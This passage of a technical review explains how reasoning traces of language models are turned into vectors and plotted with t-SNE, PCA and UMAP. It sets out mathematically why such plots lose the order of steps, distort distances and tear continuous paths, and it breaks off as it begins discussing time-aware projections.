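# Temporal order in visualisations of model reasoning: the limits of t-SNE and the dynamic alternatives

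## How reasoning steps become points on a t-SNE plot

Large language models often work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. They may restate the problem, try an approach and drop it, or check a result. This sequence of steps is called a reasoning trace, and researchers study traces to learn how models reach their answers and where they go wrong. There are too many traces to read, so researchers often turn each step into a point and draw the points on a flat plot with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or a similar method. The plot places similar steps close together, but its calculation ignores the order of the steps, which is a problem because a trace is a sequence.

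### Traces, steps and states

Traces can be long. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) counted the steps that a 14-billion-parameter open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family takes on different kinds of question. The model averaged 14 steps on grade-school word problems, 95 on competition mathematics, 187 on doctoral-level science questions and 469 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics olympiad qualifier. At about 28 tokens (word pieces) per step, an average AIME trace is about 13,000 tokens long.

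A picture is useful in practice because reasoning traces are slow to read. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates 30 seconds per trace, or 50 minutes for 100 traces. At that rate 10,000 traces would take more than 80 hours, and 30 seconds looks very optimistic for anything like an AIME trace. Reading also produces impressions instead of counts, and the paper warns that summaries based on it are subjective or biased. Even a single trace is hard to read, and *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) describes traces as verbose, complex and cognitively demanding.

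Plotting a reasoning step requires deciding where it begins and ends, and there is no agreed definition. Belkhiter and colleagues found four approaches in the literature: cutting at every token or sentence, cutting at every paragraph, having the model emit special markers as it writes (or cutting where its uncertainty changes), and asking a language model to divide up the text. The paragraph rule, which treats every blank line as a boundary, is the most common. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) also says that the vast majority of work uses it, and cautions that a language model asked to divide up a long trace does so differently from one attempt to the next and may alter the text.

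Splitting a trace at blank lines rarely puts two thoughts in one step, but it often divides a single thought. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, sampled 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces and had three language models judge whether the reasoning moved on to something new at each one. The models found a shift at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28% in the other, so roughly two in three fell in the middle of a thought. Inside steps, they found a shift in only 2.5% and 1% of cases.

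Rules based on wording give coarser steps. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits traces at transition words such as "Now" and merges very short pieces. On 545 traces from a science benchmark, this gave 62 steps per trace, 91.5% of which matched a reference segmentation by GPT-5 Mini. Belkhiter and colleagues split at blank lines and got 187 steps per trace on questions from the same benchmark. The models differ, so the splitting rule may not explain the whole gap, but one trace could plausibly yield three times as many points under one rule as under another. Anything a plot seems to show about the number of steps, or how tightly they bunch, therefore depends on the splitting rule.

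Some researchers avoid the problem by fixing the format. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, prompted models to open each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. Even without that instruction, one of their models, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, used the format in 64.5% of its answers to grade-school problems. In latent reasoning, a model passes vectors to itself instead of writing words, so there is no text to divide into steps. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, studied small models that produce exactly six such vectors per question, and each vector is a step.

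A step is one unit of the trace, and a state is the question plus all the steps so far. After the third step of a solution, the state contains the question and three steps, while the third step alone may be just "So x = 4." A point on a plot can stand for either a step or a state, depending on how the researcher turned the text into numbers.

### Three ways to get a vector

The simplest method uses a separate text-embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran each step on its own through all-mpnet-base-v2, a small public embedding model. The resulting numbers represent only what the step says. The method needs no access to the model that did the reasoning, so it can be used wherever the text is available. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that using a different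 embedding model, dividing the text into steps differently or changing the distance measure can alter the geometry even when the logic of the text stays the same.

The second source is the reasoning model itself. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a vector of activations for that token, called the hidden state. Sun and colleagues took the hidden state at the token immediately before each "Step" marker, when the model has finished one step and not yet begun the next. This vector depends on all the text so far, because the model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on every previous token. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) notes that although the computation depends on history, each hidden state is still a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, so one can measure distances between hidden states.

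A hidden state does not always reflect all the reasoning so far. *CoRE* (2025) also uses the hidden state at the last token of a step, but it defines each step as a separate input to the model, so the vector describes that step alone, much as a text embedding does. Two plots with "hidden states" in the caption may therefore show quite different things, and the states may also come from different layers. Extracting hidden states requires a model whose internals are open to inspection.

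Zhou and colleagues use a third kind of vector, made up of the probabilities the model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question. They compute it after each step, and a question with five options yields five numbers. The vector depends on the whole state but captures only how strongly the model leans towards each answer. Two states with different content are therefore plotted at the same point if the model gives the options the same probabilities in both. The method needs a fixed list of options and access to the model's probabilities, which in their study ruled out closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini.

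Suppose a model writes "Let me check that again" at step 10 and again at step 60. If each step's text is embedded on its own, the two vectors are identical. Hidden states computed from the full context will normally differ, because fifty more steps precede the second remark. Vectors of answer probabilities will differ only if the model's preference among the answers has changed between the two steps. The vectors are computed before t-SNE is applied, so no later choice of plot can recover a difference they do not contain.

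### How t-SNE places the points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, designed the method for images, word counts and other data with many dimensions. The input is a list of n vectors x₁ to xₙ in feature space, the original space of the vectors before any flattening. The output is a list of n positions y₁ to yₙ in the plane. For reasoning traces the input is usually one big pool. Duraipandian and colleagues, for example, put the six states of every question into a single list, run the projection on the list, and afterwards regroup the results by question and step.

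**Similarities in feature space.** For each point i, the algorithm centres a bell curve (a Gaussian) on it and converts the distance to every other point j into a probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), with k running over all points except i

This is the probability of picking j as a neighbour of i at random, when each point's chance is proportional to the height of the curve at its distance from i. The curve's width, σᵢ, is called the bandwidth. For example, if a point has only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 3, and the bandwidth is 1, the curve's heights are exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 and exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. Dividing each height by their sum gives the first row below. In the second row, the far neighbour is at distance 6 instead.

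| Distance of near neighbour | Distance of far neighbour | Probability of near | Probability of far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 6 | 1.000 | 0.00000003 |

Doubling the far distance moves less than 2% of the probability.

**The bandwidth.** Users do not set σᵢ directly. They choose a neighbour perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that produces it. The definition is

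Perp(Pᵢ) = 2^H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the other points. The first row of the table has a perplexity of only about 1.1, so in effect the point has one neighbour. Setting the perplexity to 1.5 would give a bandwidth of about 1.5 and a probability of 0.14 for the far neighbour. If the far neighbour were at distance 6, the search would widen the bandwidth to about 3.1 and the probability would again be 0.14. In this two-neighbour example, once the perplexity is set, the probabilities depend only on which neighbour is closer.

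van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range for the setting, and the default in scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used implementation, is 30. Compare that with the 14 steps of an average grade-school trace. At a neighbour perplexity of 30 a point has more effective neighbours than its own trace has steps, so much of its position depends on steps from other traces.

**Symmetry.** The probability of j given i need not equal that of i given j, because the two points have different bandwidths. The algorithm averages them and rescales so that all pairs together sum to 1:

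pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

The averaging also ensures that a point far from all the others still has a significant influence on the cost function. Without it, the point's position on the plot would be close to arbitrary.

**Similarities in the plane.** On the plot, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k ≠ l

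This curve falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian, and t-SNE uses it because a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all lie at the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. Drawing the small distances accurately therefore leaves too little area for the points at moderate distances. The earlier version of the method, which used a Gaussian for both the feature space and the plot, crowded those points together in the centre. The slower fall-off lets a moderate distance in feature space become a much larger one on the plot, which partly accounts for the white gaps between clusters.

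**The cost.** The algorithm then looks for positions that bring the qᵢⱼ close to the pᵢⱼ. It scores the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The cost penalises separating true neighbours more than placing distant points together. If two true neighbours have p = 0.10 but the plot places them far apart, so that q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the cost, using natural logarithms. If two distant points have p = 0.01 but the plot places them close together, so that q = 0.10, the pair's own term is −0.02. The only penalty is indirect, since that pair uses up probability that real neighbours could have had. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, treat this asymmetry as the purpose of the design. They explain that the cost does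 not penalise a mismatch where pᵢⱼ is close to zero, so the method keeps local structure and lets large distances distort. Methods that make this trade-off are called neighbour embeddings.

**The search.** No formula gives the best positions directly. The algorithm starts from some layout and improves it by gradient descent, which means moving every point a little in the direction that lowers the cost, over and over. The gradient for point i is

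∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

The layout works like a set of springs. Pairs that are too far apart for their similarity in feature space (p larger than q) pull together, and pairs that are too close push apart. In the earlier example of a point with two neighbours and a fixed bandwidth of 1, the far neighbour's share of the pull, calculated from that point, falls from 2% at distance 3 to practically zero at distance 6, so the layout barely changes. If the far neighbour has close neighbours of its own, it will sit with them in either case. A jump between consecutive reasoning steps can therefore double in length in feature space and look the same on the plot.

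van der Maaten and Hinton began with a tiny random cloud of points and ran 1,000 rounds. For the first 50 they multiplied every pᵢⱼ by 4, a trick they named early exaggeration, which draws clusters tight and leaves them room to move past one another. scikit-learn now starts from a PCA layout by default and exaggerates by a factor of 12. The starting layout matters because the cost has many local low points, and different starts can end in different plots. Left, right, top and bottom mean nothing on the finished page.

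In a t-SNE plot, colour is added after the points are positioned. Van der Maaten and Hinton used the class of each image only to pick a colour or symbol, never to compute a position. Sun and colleagues likewise colour each hidden state in their t-SNE plot by its step number, so any order a viewer sees comes from the colours and from any resemblance between states at the same step. Poličar and Zupan (2024) write in *Uncovering Temporal Patterns in Visualizations of High-Dimensional Data* that the standard methods treat data as independent collections of points.

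### The other perplexity

"Perplexity" has a second meaning in work on language models, and the two can turn up a page apart. Text perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a piece of text. For a text c of |c| tokens that follows a state s, it is

p(c|s)^(−1/|c|)

or one over the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, report a text perplexity of 1.54 for answers that follow a complete trace, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.65 per token. Lower means more confident.

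Text perplexity and neighbour perplexity are both exponentials of an average surprise, and both equal 8 when there are eight equally likely possibilities. Their uses are unrelated, since text perplexity is a measurement, while neighbour perplexity is a setting chosen by the person making the plot. Zhou and colleagues use both. They convert answer probabilities into text perplexities to get their vectors, then run t-SNE on those vectors, which requires setting the neighbour perplexity.

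### PCA and UMAP

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is much older and simpler than t-SNE. It finds the direction in feature space along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and uses the two as the axes of the plot. The projection is then fixed and linear, so every point goes through the same formula, a new point can be added without moving the others, and a given movement in feature space produces the same movement on the page wherever it starts. Unlike t-SNE, PCA gives priority to keeping dissimilar points far apart and can blur close neighbours. It can also discard much of the variation in the data. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) applied PCA to hidden states taken sentence by sentence and needed 40 components to capture about half of the variance, while a plot shows only two. Many people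 use the methods together, as van der Maaten and Hinton did when they reduced their data to 30 dimensions with PCA before applying t-SNE.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is a neighbour embedding like t-SNE. It gives each point weighted links to its nearest neighbours in feature space, then uses gradient descent to arrange the points in the plane so that the link weights there match. It differs from t-SNE mainly in its loss function, a "fuzzy cross-entropy", which also directly penalises placing unlinked points close together. Duraipandian and colleagues say that UMAP balances local and global structure. Calder and colleagues group it with t-SNE as a method that protects local structure and allows large distances to distort, which is the safer assumption when reading a UMAP plot. UMAP is also common in this field. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal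 Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) has a grid of UMAP plots with faithful reasoning in blue and unfaithful reasoning in red. The columns are layers of the model, so reading from left to right follows the computation through the network, not the sequence of reasoning steps.

### What a reader wants to know

The mix of steps in a reasoning trace changes as the trace proceeds. Hwang and colleagues had language models label steps from traces of more than 300 steps. In one of their two collections, planning made up 33% of the first twelve steps and 6% of the last twelve, while conclusions rose from none to 30%. Backtracking was most frequent in the middle. Belkhiter and colleagues found that when a model ends up with the right answer, it has on average already reached it a third of the way through, and that verification steps become more common from then on. A person who sees clusters,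 gaps and perhaps a few stray points in a t-SNE plot of reasoning steps will want to know what the model did first, next and last.

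## What the mathematics says about order, distance and continuity

A t-SNE plot cannot by itself show the order of the reasoning steps, because t-SNE does not use that order in its calculation. The method also distorts the distances between steps, can make a gradual change look like a jump, and gives each run its own coordinates. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, colouring the points by step number shows their order but does not correct the distances.

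### The order of the steps

The objective that t-SNE minimises is a sum over pairs of points, and it depends only on the distances between points in feature space and on the plot. Shuffling the rows of the data file while keeping every point at its position on the plot leaves each pair with the same p and q, so the sum is unchanged. Every layout that was possible before the shuffle is therefore still possible, with the same objective value.

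If five states lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, a trace that visits them from left to right makes four moves of length 1 and covers a distance of 4. A trace that visits them in the order 0, 4, 1, 3, 2 makes moves of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and covers 10. The first trace looks like steady progress, and the second looks like a search that swings between extremes before settling in the middle. The distances between the five points are the same for both traces, so the unlabelled t-SNE plots are the same too. Five states have 120 possible orders. The 14 steps of an average grade-school trace have about 87 billion, and the unlabelled points fit all of them equally well.

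A t-SNE plot hides returns to an earlier state in the same way. In the sequence 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, the model goes back once and redoes a step. In 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, it pauses twice but never goes back. Both sequences contain the same seven vectors in a different order. Because t-SNE places identical vectors at or very near the same point, a reader sees roughly five spots in either case.

In practice, shuffling the rows of the file can change the picture if the program assigns random starting positions row by row. This change comes from the random starting positions and holds no information about the sequence. Row order can also determine which dots cover others. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a study of how small transformers learn cellular automata, shuffles the plotting order so that one group of points doesn't systematically hide another. To show the order of the steps, a researcher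 has to change the vectors, the drawing or the function that t-SNE minimises, as time-aware projections do.

### Lengths, speeds and angles

Joining the points of a t-SNE plot in order does not show how far the model moved at each step, how fast, or whether it changed direction. The formula for the neighbour probabilities explains why. If every distance becomes ten times longer, the bandwidth search makes σᵢ ten times larger and the probabilities stay the same. Adding a constant c to every squared distance also leaves them unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(−c/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels.

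Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, base several of their results on this cancellation. It could arise in reasoning traces if each step contains something unique to it, such as a particular number or turn of phrase, and this unique part has the same size in every step but points in a direction that no other step uses. Every squared distance between steps then grows by the same constant. The table shows what happens to the five states on a line if the constant is 100.

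| | Five states on a line | With a private part added to each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path length in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 40.2 |
| Path length in the order 0, 4, 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 41.5 |
| Cosine between consecutive moves, in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | −0.49 |
| Possible t-SNE layouts | the same | the same |

The second trace travels two and a half times as far as the first in the left column, but only 3% further in the right column. The orderly trace also changes from a straight line to a path that turns by about 119 degrees at every step. A reader could not tell the two datasets apart by looking at the plot.

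The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are by comparing distances within a cluster to distances between clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with clusters, there is another with exactly the same t-SNE layouts at every neighbour perplexity but a silhouette score that is as small a fraction of the original's as one likes. They built such a dataset for a real set of 2,638 cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's. The new dataset preserves the ranking of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour and so on.

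Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot place one point very far from all the others, whatever the input. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. A step in which the model goes badly off track could therefore appear among normal steps.

The distortion also appears in measurements. In *P-JEPA*, Tristram, Killeen and colleagues (2026) study videos of people carrying out procedures such as fitting a computer's motherboard. They compare ordinary video features, computed from short clips, with features from their own model, which adds context from earlier in the video. For both types of feature, they trace each video's path from segment to segment, once in feature space and once on a t-SNE plot, and measure its straightness as the distance from start to end divided by the length of the path.

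| Median across videos | Ordinary features | Features with context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine distance between consecutive segments, feature space | 0.034 | 0.338 |
| Median step length, t-SNE plot | 1.24 | 0.59 |
| Straightness, feature space | 0.059 | 0.084 |
| Straightness, t-SNE plot | 0.028 | 0.214 |

The steps became ten times longer by cosine distance and half as long on the plot. The two plots have no common scale, so their lengths are not comparable, but straightness is a ratio and needs no scale. Straightness rose by a factor of 1.4 in feature space and 7.6 on the plot. Tristram and colleagues warn that t-SNE does not preserve global distances, path lengths or angles, and that nobody should read the plot's figures as the geometry of the features.

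The remedy is to measure in feature space and use the plot only for visual inspection. In their study of latent reasoning, Duraipandian and colleagues use the original vectors to compute the length of each step, the total length of the path and the cosine between consecutive steps. These measurements still need a baseline. For models trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to reason in vectors instead of words, the cosines were mostly negative, which they describe as opposing transitions. But a sequence of unrelated vectors in many dimensions also gives a cosine of about −0.5, because the step into each state adds that state's vector and the next step subtracts it. A moderately negative cosine is therefore weak evidence that the model is reversing anything.

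### Smooth paths drawn as jumps

PCA uses a fixed formula, so one can calculate where a slightly different state would land. t-SNE returns positions only for the points in its input. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, extend it to new points. They run t-SNE once, freeze the layout, add a new vector x, and look for the position y that minimises the part of the loss involving the new point. Doing this for every possible x gives a map from feature space to the plot, which they call the leave-one-out map.

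The map is an approximation, since the other points would also shift a little in a full run. Liu and colleagues found that adding or removing a point changed the layout by about 3% to 7% of its overall size, across four datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points each.

For their main demonstration they drew 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds and ran t-SNE with neighbour perplexities of 5 and 50. The clouds were two-dimensional, like the plot, so t-SNE could in principle have reproduced them exactly. They then moved an extra point in a straight line from one centre to the other:

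x(t) = t·c₁ + (1 − t)·c₂, with t running from 0 to 1

Between t = 0.47 and t = 0.48, the extra point moved 1% of the distance between the cluster centres, but on the plot it jumped from one cluster to the other.

The leap happens because the cost, as a function of the new point's position, has two separate valleys, one in each cluster. As x moves, one valley becomes shallower and the other deeper. The best position is at the bottom of whichever is deeper, so it switches all at once when they draw level. Liu and colleagues also derive the force on the new point near the midpoint, under the assumption that the clusters sit far apart on the plot, at θ and −θ:

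force ≈ (y∥ − y⊥ + εθ) / ‖θ‖²

Here y∥ is the part of the point's position along the line joining the clusters, y⊥ is the part at right angles to it, and ε measures how much more the point resembles one cluster than the other. The term with the minus sign pulls the point onto the line. The y∥ term, which has a plus sign, pushes the point along the line, away from the middle, and the push grows as the point moves. The middle is therefore an unstable equilibrium, and a tiny change in ε decides which way the point goes.

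A small neighbour perplexity causes a different problem. It gives the loss function many local minima, so when a point moves at constant speed in feature space, its position on the plot stays near one minimum and then jumps to the next. On a plot of reasoning steps, this would look like distinct phases. Liu and colleagues find that a larger neighbour perplexity usually reduces the effect, though it can also merge real clusters.

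A trace that passes gradually from setting up equations to checking an answer may therefore appear as two tight groups with a gap between them, just like a trace that changes abruptly. It is somewhat uncertain how often this happens, because the leave-one-out map describes one extra point in a finished layout. If hundreds of traces pass through the same intermediate states, those states become one another's neighbours and might keep the two groups connected. But dense sampling doesn't guarantee this. Liu and colleagues also ran t-SNE on 1,000 points from a smooth rolled-up sheet, with a perplexity of 150, and it split the sheet in two.

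Their remedy is a perturbation score, which measures how far a point's position moves when its vector is changed by a moderate amount. High scores accurately marked the tear in the rolled-up sheet. With all their shortcuts, the calculation took about half a second per point on a laptop for a set of 5,000 images. A researcher could score the points on either side of a suspicious jump before interpreting it.

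Calder and colleagues give a more general reason why t-SNE tears data. They treat the layout as a map T from feature space to the plot and ask what the cost becomes as the number of points grows and the bandwidths shrink. For a smooth map into the plane, after suitable rescaling and up to a constant, it approaches

E(T) = average of log |DT·w|² + log ∫ ρ(y)² dy

DT·w is how much the map stretches a small step in direction w, and the average is over all the data and all directions. This term pulls neighbours together. The other term, in which ρ is the density of points on the plot, pushes the points apart.

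The logarithm lets the map tear continuous data with little penalty. For data on a line, the pull behaves roughly like log(1 + slope²). If the map opens a gap of height 1 over a stretch of width 1/n, the slope there is n, and the gap adds about (1/n)·log(1 + n²) to the penalty. That is 0.46 for n = 10 and 0.014 for n = 1,000, and it goes to zero as the gap becomes a clean break. In the older method, SNE, the pull grows with the square of the slope, so the same gap adds about n, and the penalty for a clean break is infinite. The change that fixed crowding in the centre of the plot therefore also removed almost all of the penalty for tearing.

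### Layouts from separate runs

Turning, flipping or sliding a whole t-SNE layout leaves every distance on it unchanged, so the objective function has the same value wherever the layout sits and whichever way it faces. One layout can therefore be moved in these ways to fit another layout of the same points, unless the two runs ended in different local minima, with clusters and tears in different places.

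Calder and colleagues show how easily t-SNE breaks up a continuous line, using 2,500 points on a line and a plot that is also a line. From a random start, t-SNE broke the line in many places and ended at a clearly higher loss. Starting from the original positions, it kept the points in order but still opened several gaps. Only a start at the theoretical optimum gave a nearly smooth result, and its loss was only about 0.3% lower than that of the layout with gaps, so the loss barely distinguishes the two.

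Calder and colleagues ask whether t-SNE plots of fresh samples from the same source become alike as the samples grow. They prove that the loss of any given smooth map T approaches E(T), but this does not show that the layouts themselves converge. For data on a line plotted on a line, E has one smooth minimiser and infinitely many discontinuous ones with the same value of E. If the data have more dimensions than the plot, as any real set of hidden states does, E has no minimiser at all, because one can always lower it further by cutting the data into thinner strips and spreading them out.

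A large t-SNE plot does not necessarily break into pieces. Each further drop in the loss of a given size requires multiplying the number of cuts, and Calder and colleagues think gradient descent is unlikely to find arrangements with so many. They also show that for a fixed bandwidth the penalty from the cuts eventually exceeds the gain. Whether the plots converge, and to what, remains open.

A single extra point can also make clusters disappear from the plot. Bergam and colleagues showed this with a mixture of two high-dimensional Gaussian clouds, which t-SNE separated correctly until they added one point at the overall mean. In many dimensions, the mean can be closer to every point than the points are to each other, so the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of all the others. This result does not necessarily contradict the 3% to 7% that Liu and colleagues measured, because they added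 ordinary points and started the second run from the first layout. They reused the layout because separate starts can give different results, so their figure is of little use for comparing two independent runs.

This matters whenever a study shows several t-SNE panels side by side. *Spatial Induction Heads* has a panel for each of five stages inside a model. Each panel comes from a separate run on 6,400 points, which starts from PCA and uses a perplexity of 30 and the same random seed. The fixed seed lets others reproduce each panel, but it does not give the panels common axes, and the paper presents them only as qualitative pictures. If a researcher made separate runs for the first and second fifths of a set of reasoning traces, a cluster's move from left to right between panels would also mean nothing. Running t-SNE once on all the states and then dividing the result into panels avoids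 the problem.

Ordinary t-SNE has no formula for placing traces that arrive after the layout is made. *Online t-SNE for single-cell RNA-seq* (Ma and Chen, 2024) fixes the old positions and fits only the new points, using a loss function that compares them both to the old points and to each other. Old and new points then share one set of coordinates, but any tears in the old layout remain.

### What other projections, colours and lines restore

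Much of this criticism of t-SNE also applies to other methods. PCA uses the covariance of the data, which is a sum over points and so doesn't depend on their order. UMAP uses a list of nearest neighbours, which contains no step numbers. Duraipandian and colleagues describe UMAP's layouts as stable and suited to continuous trajectories, but Liu and colleagues list it among the methods whose maps contain jumps, and they found similar patterns in the other neighbour embeddings they tried.

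PCA does differ on distance and continuity, because it is linear. It computes positions as y = W(x − m), where m is the mean of the data and the two rows of W are perpendicular directions of length 1. For two consecutive states this gives

yₜ₊₁ − yₜ = W(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)

Because the projection W is linear, two successive moves appear as the sum of their arrows. Averaging the arrows of many traces also gives the arrow of the average move, which is not true of t-SNE. Small moves stay small because W never lengthens a move.

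Because of the last property, a PCA plot is better evidence that two states are far apart than that they are close. States are at least as far apart in feature space as they are on the plot, but states that look close may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. This is a serious limitation when even 40 components hold only about half the variance, as with the sentence-level hidden states in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*. Unlike t-SNE, though, PCA gives a measure of how much the plot leaves out. For the five states on a line, the first component would hold 100% of the variance. With the private parts added, the five would still be in the right order along that component, but its share would fall to 29%.

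Colouring points by step number shows roughly when each state occurred, so a reader can immediately distinguish the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 from 0, 4, 1, 3, 2. If the plot pools many traces, however, colour does not show which points at steps 4 and 5 belong to the same trace. Lines between consecutive steps show this, as well as returns to earlier states, until there are too many lines to follow. An average olympiad trace has 469 steps and would need 468 lines.

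Drawing lines between successive points on a t-SNE plot does not change the points' positions. A long line may mark a large move, or a small move between nearby states that t-SNE has placed far apart, and the space under the line need not correspond to anything the model passed through. Lines may even be more misleading than separate dots, because a connected path encourages readers to judge speed and direction.

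### When the vectors carry the order

A t-SNE plot can reflect temporal order even though shuffling the input rows does not change the result. If each vector contains some information about earlier states, states that are close in time will also be close in feature space, and t-SNE will tend to keep them in sequence because it keeps neighbours together.

Embeddings of single steps are the least promising case. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) acknowledges that the step embeddings it uses mainly encode similarity of content and do not explicitly model sequential order. It also claims that steps far apart in a chain remain clearly different in the embedding space. That will often be true, because the subject usually changes, but it fails whenever the model repeats itself.

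In the videos studied by Tristram and colleagues, fitting a motherboard and removing one look almost the same in a short clip, because both involve turning the same screws. The same t-SNE algorithm mixed the two actions when given ordinary features but separated them into two clusters when the features included the earlier part of the video. Across all videos, the share of segments whose nearest neighbour in feature space was the segment just before or after rose from 47% to 80% with the added context. Hidden states computed from the full text could also carry temporal order, but this needs to be tested.

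A simple model shows how this could work. Let each state be the previous state plus a new piece,

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

and let all the pieces have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. The squared distance between states s and t is then |t − s|, the number of steps between them. The nearest neighbours of every state are the one before it and the one after it, so t-SNE has good reason to draw a string with the states in order, tears aside. It still cannot tell which end is the start, because |t − s| is the same in both directions.

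### The curve that a random walk draws

The same model can mislead anyone who switches to PCA. In a space with many dimensions, pieces chosen at random are nearly at right angles to one another, so even a random trace, which adds an unrelated piece at each step, would satisfy the model almost perfectly. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what such a walk looks like under PCA.

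They show that for a long walk of n steps, in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position along component k at step t is proportional to

(1/k) · cos(πkt/n)

and that component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is about 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The coordinates are smooth waves, although every step was random. Plotted against each other, any two of them give a Lissajous curve, the kind of figure that two waves at right angles trace out.

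The first two components trace an arc of a parabola, running once from end to end, because cos 2a = 2cos² a − 1 makes the second coordinate of the walk a quadratic function of the first. A reader could easily mistake this arc for evidence that a model's reasoning moved in one direction, reached a turning point and converged on an answer.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formula very closely. The steps need not be Gaussian or equally large in all directions. They only need to average to zero, have finite variance and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. The formula is for long walks, but the shares settle quickly. With only 14 states and equal steps at right angles, the first two components already account for 61% and 16% of the variance. If the steps share a common direction, so that the walk drifts, the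 first component of a long walk captures the drift and the rest behave like the components of a walk without drift.

*PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* examines the path that a neural network's parameters take during training. Other researchers had plotted such paths with PCA and found that two components held most of the variance. The same is true of a random walk, so this finding alone does not reveal anything specific to training. For ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, the distribution of variance resembled that of a random walk with drift.

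For reasoning traces, the result applies most directly when PCA is fitted to a single trace. Averaging many traces step by step before fitting does not avoid the arc, because the average of many independent random walks is another random walk. Fitting PCA to a large pool of separate traces need not produce a common arc, because unrelated walks move in unrelated directions.

Neither a smooth curve on a PCA plot nor a high share of variance on two components therefore proves that the reasoning has structure. One check is to shuffle the differences between consecutive states, add them up again from the same starting point and rerun the PCA. If the shuffled trace forms much the same arc, accumulation alone explains the original. Stronger evidence of structure would be many traces bending in the same direction at the same kind of step, on axes fitted to all of them together, because independent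 random walks would not be expected to do that.

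## Tests of time-aware projections on data whose order is known

A researcher can check whether a plot shows the right order only if they know the order independently, from timestamps or because the data are synthetic. The available tests mostly use cells, photographs, simulated systems and small neural networks. The papers that introduced the time-aware methods did not test them on language-model reasoning. How well the results apply to that reasoning depends partly on what each method assumes about time.

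### Two kinds of time

Some data sets measure the same items at every time step. For example, a neural network keeps the same units (the elements that compute its activations) throughout training while their behaviour changes, so a researcher can follow unit 12 from start to finish. In other data sets, such as reasoning traces, each observation occurs only once. The state after step 7 is a new state, not a second measurement of something that existed at step 6.

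*Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE* (Rauber, Falcão and Telea, 2016) defines a time-dependent dataset as a sequence of datasets in which every observation has a counterpart at every other time. Dynamic t-SNE requires such data, as do M-PHATE and MM-PHATE, which plot the units of a network. Poličar and Zupan's method requires only a record of which state follows which, so it fits a reasoning trace directly. Chronotome, a tool for timestamped text and images, requires one time per item, so it also fits.

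A researcher can put traces into the repeated form by treating each trace as an item and its steps as the times. This would work well for the six-step latent traces that Duraipandian and colleagues studied. Written traces differ in length, so a researcher would first have to cut each one into the same number of segments. Step 4 of a short trace might then line up with step 40 of a long one.

### Projections that make no use of time

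The cleanest test withholds the times from the method, then compares them with the finished plot. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *EmbedOR* on 25,000 cells from a developmental time course of stem cells. Sequencing destroys a cell, so each time point contains different cells. They compared t-SNE and UMAP with PHATE, an older method for trajectory data, and with their own method, EmbedOR.

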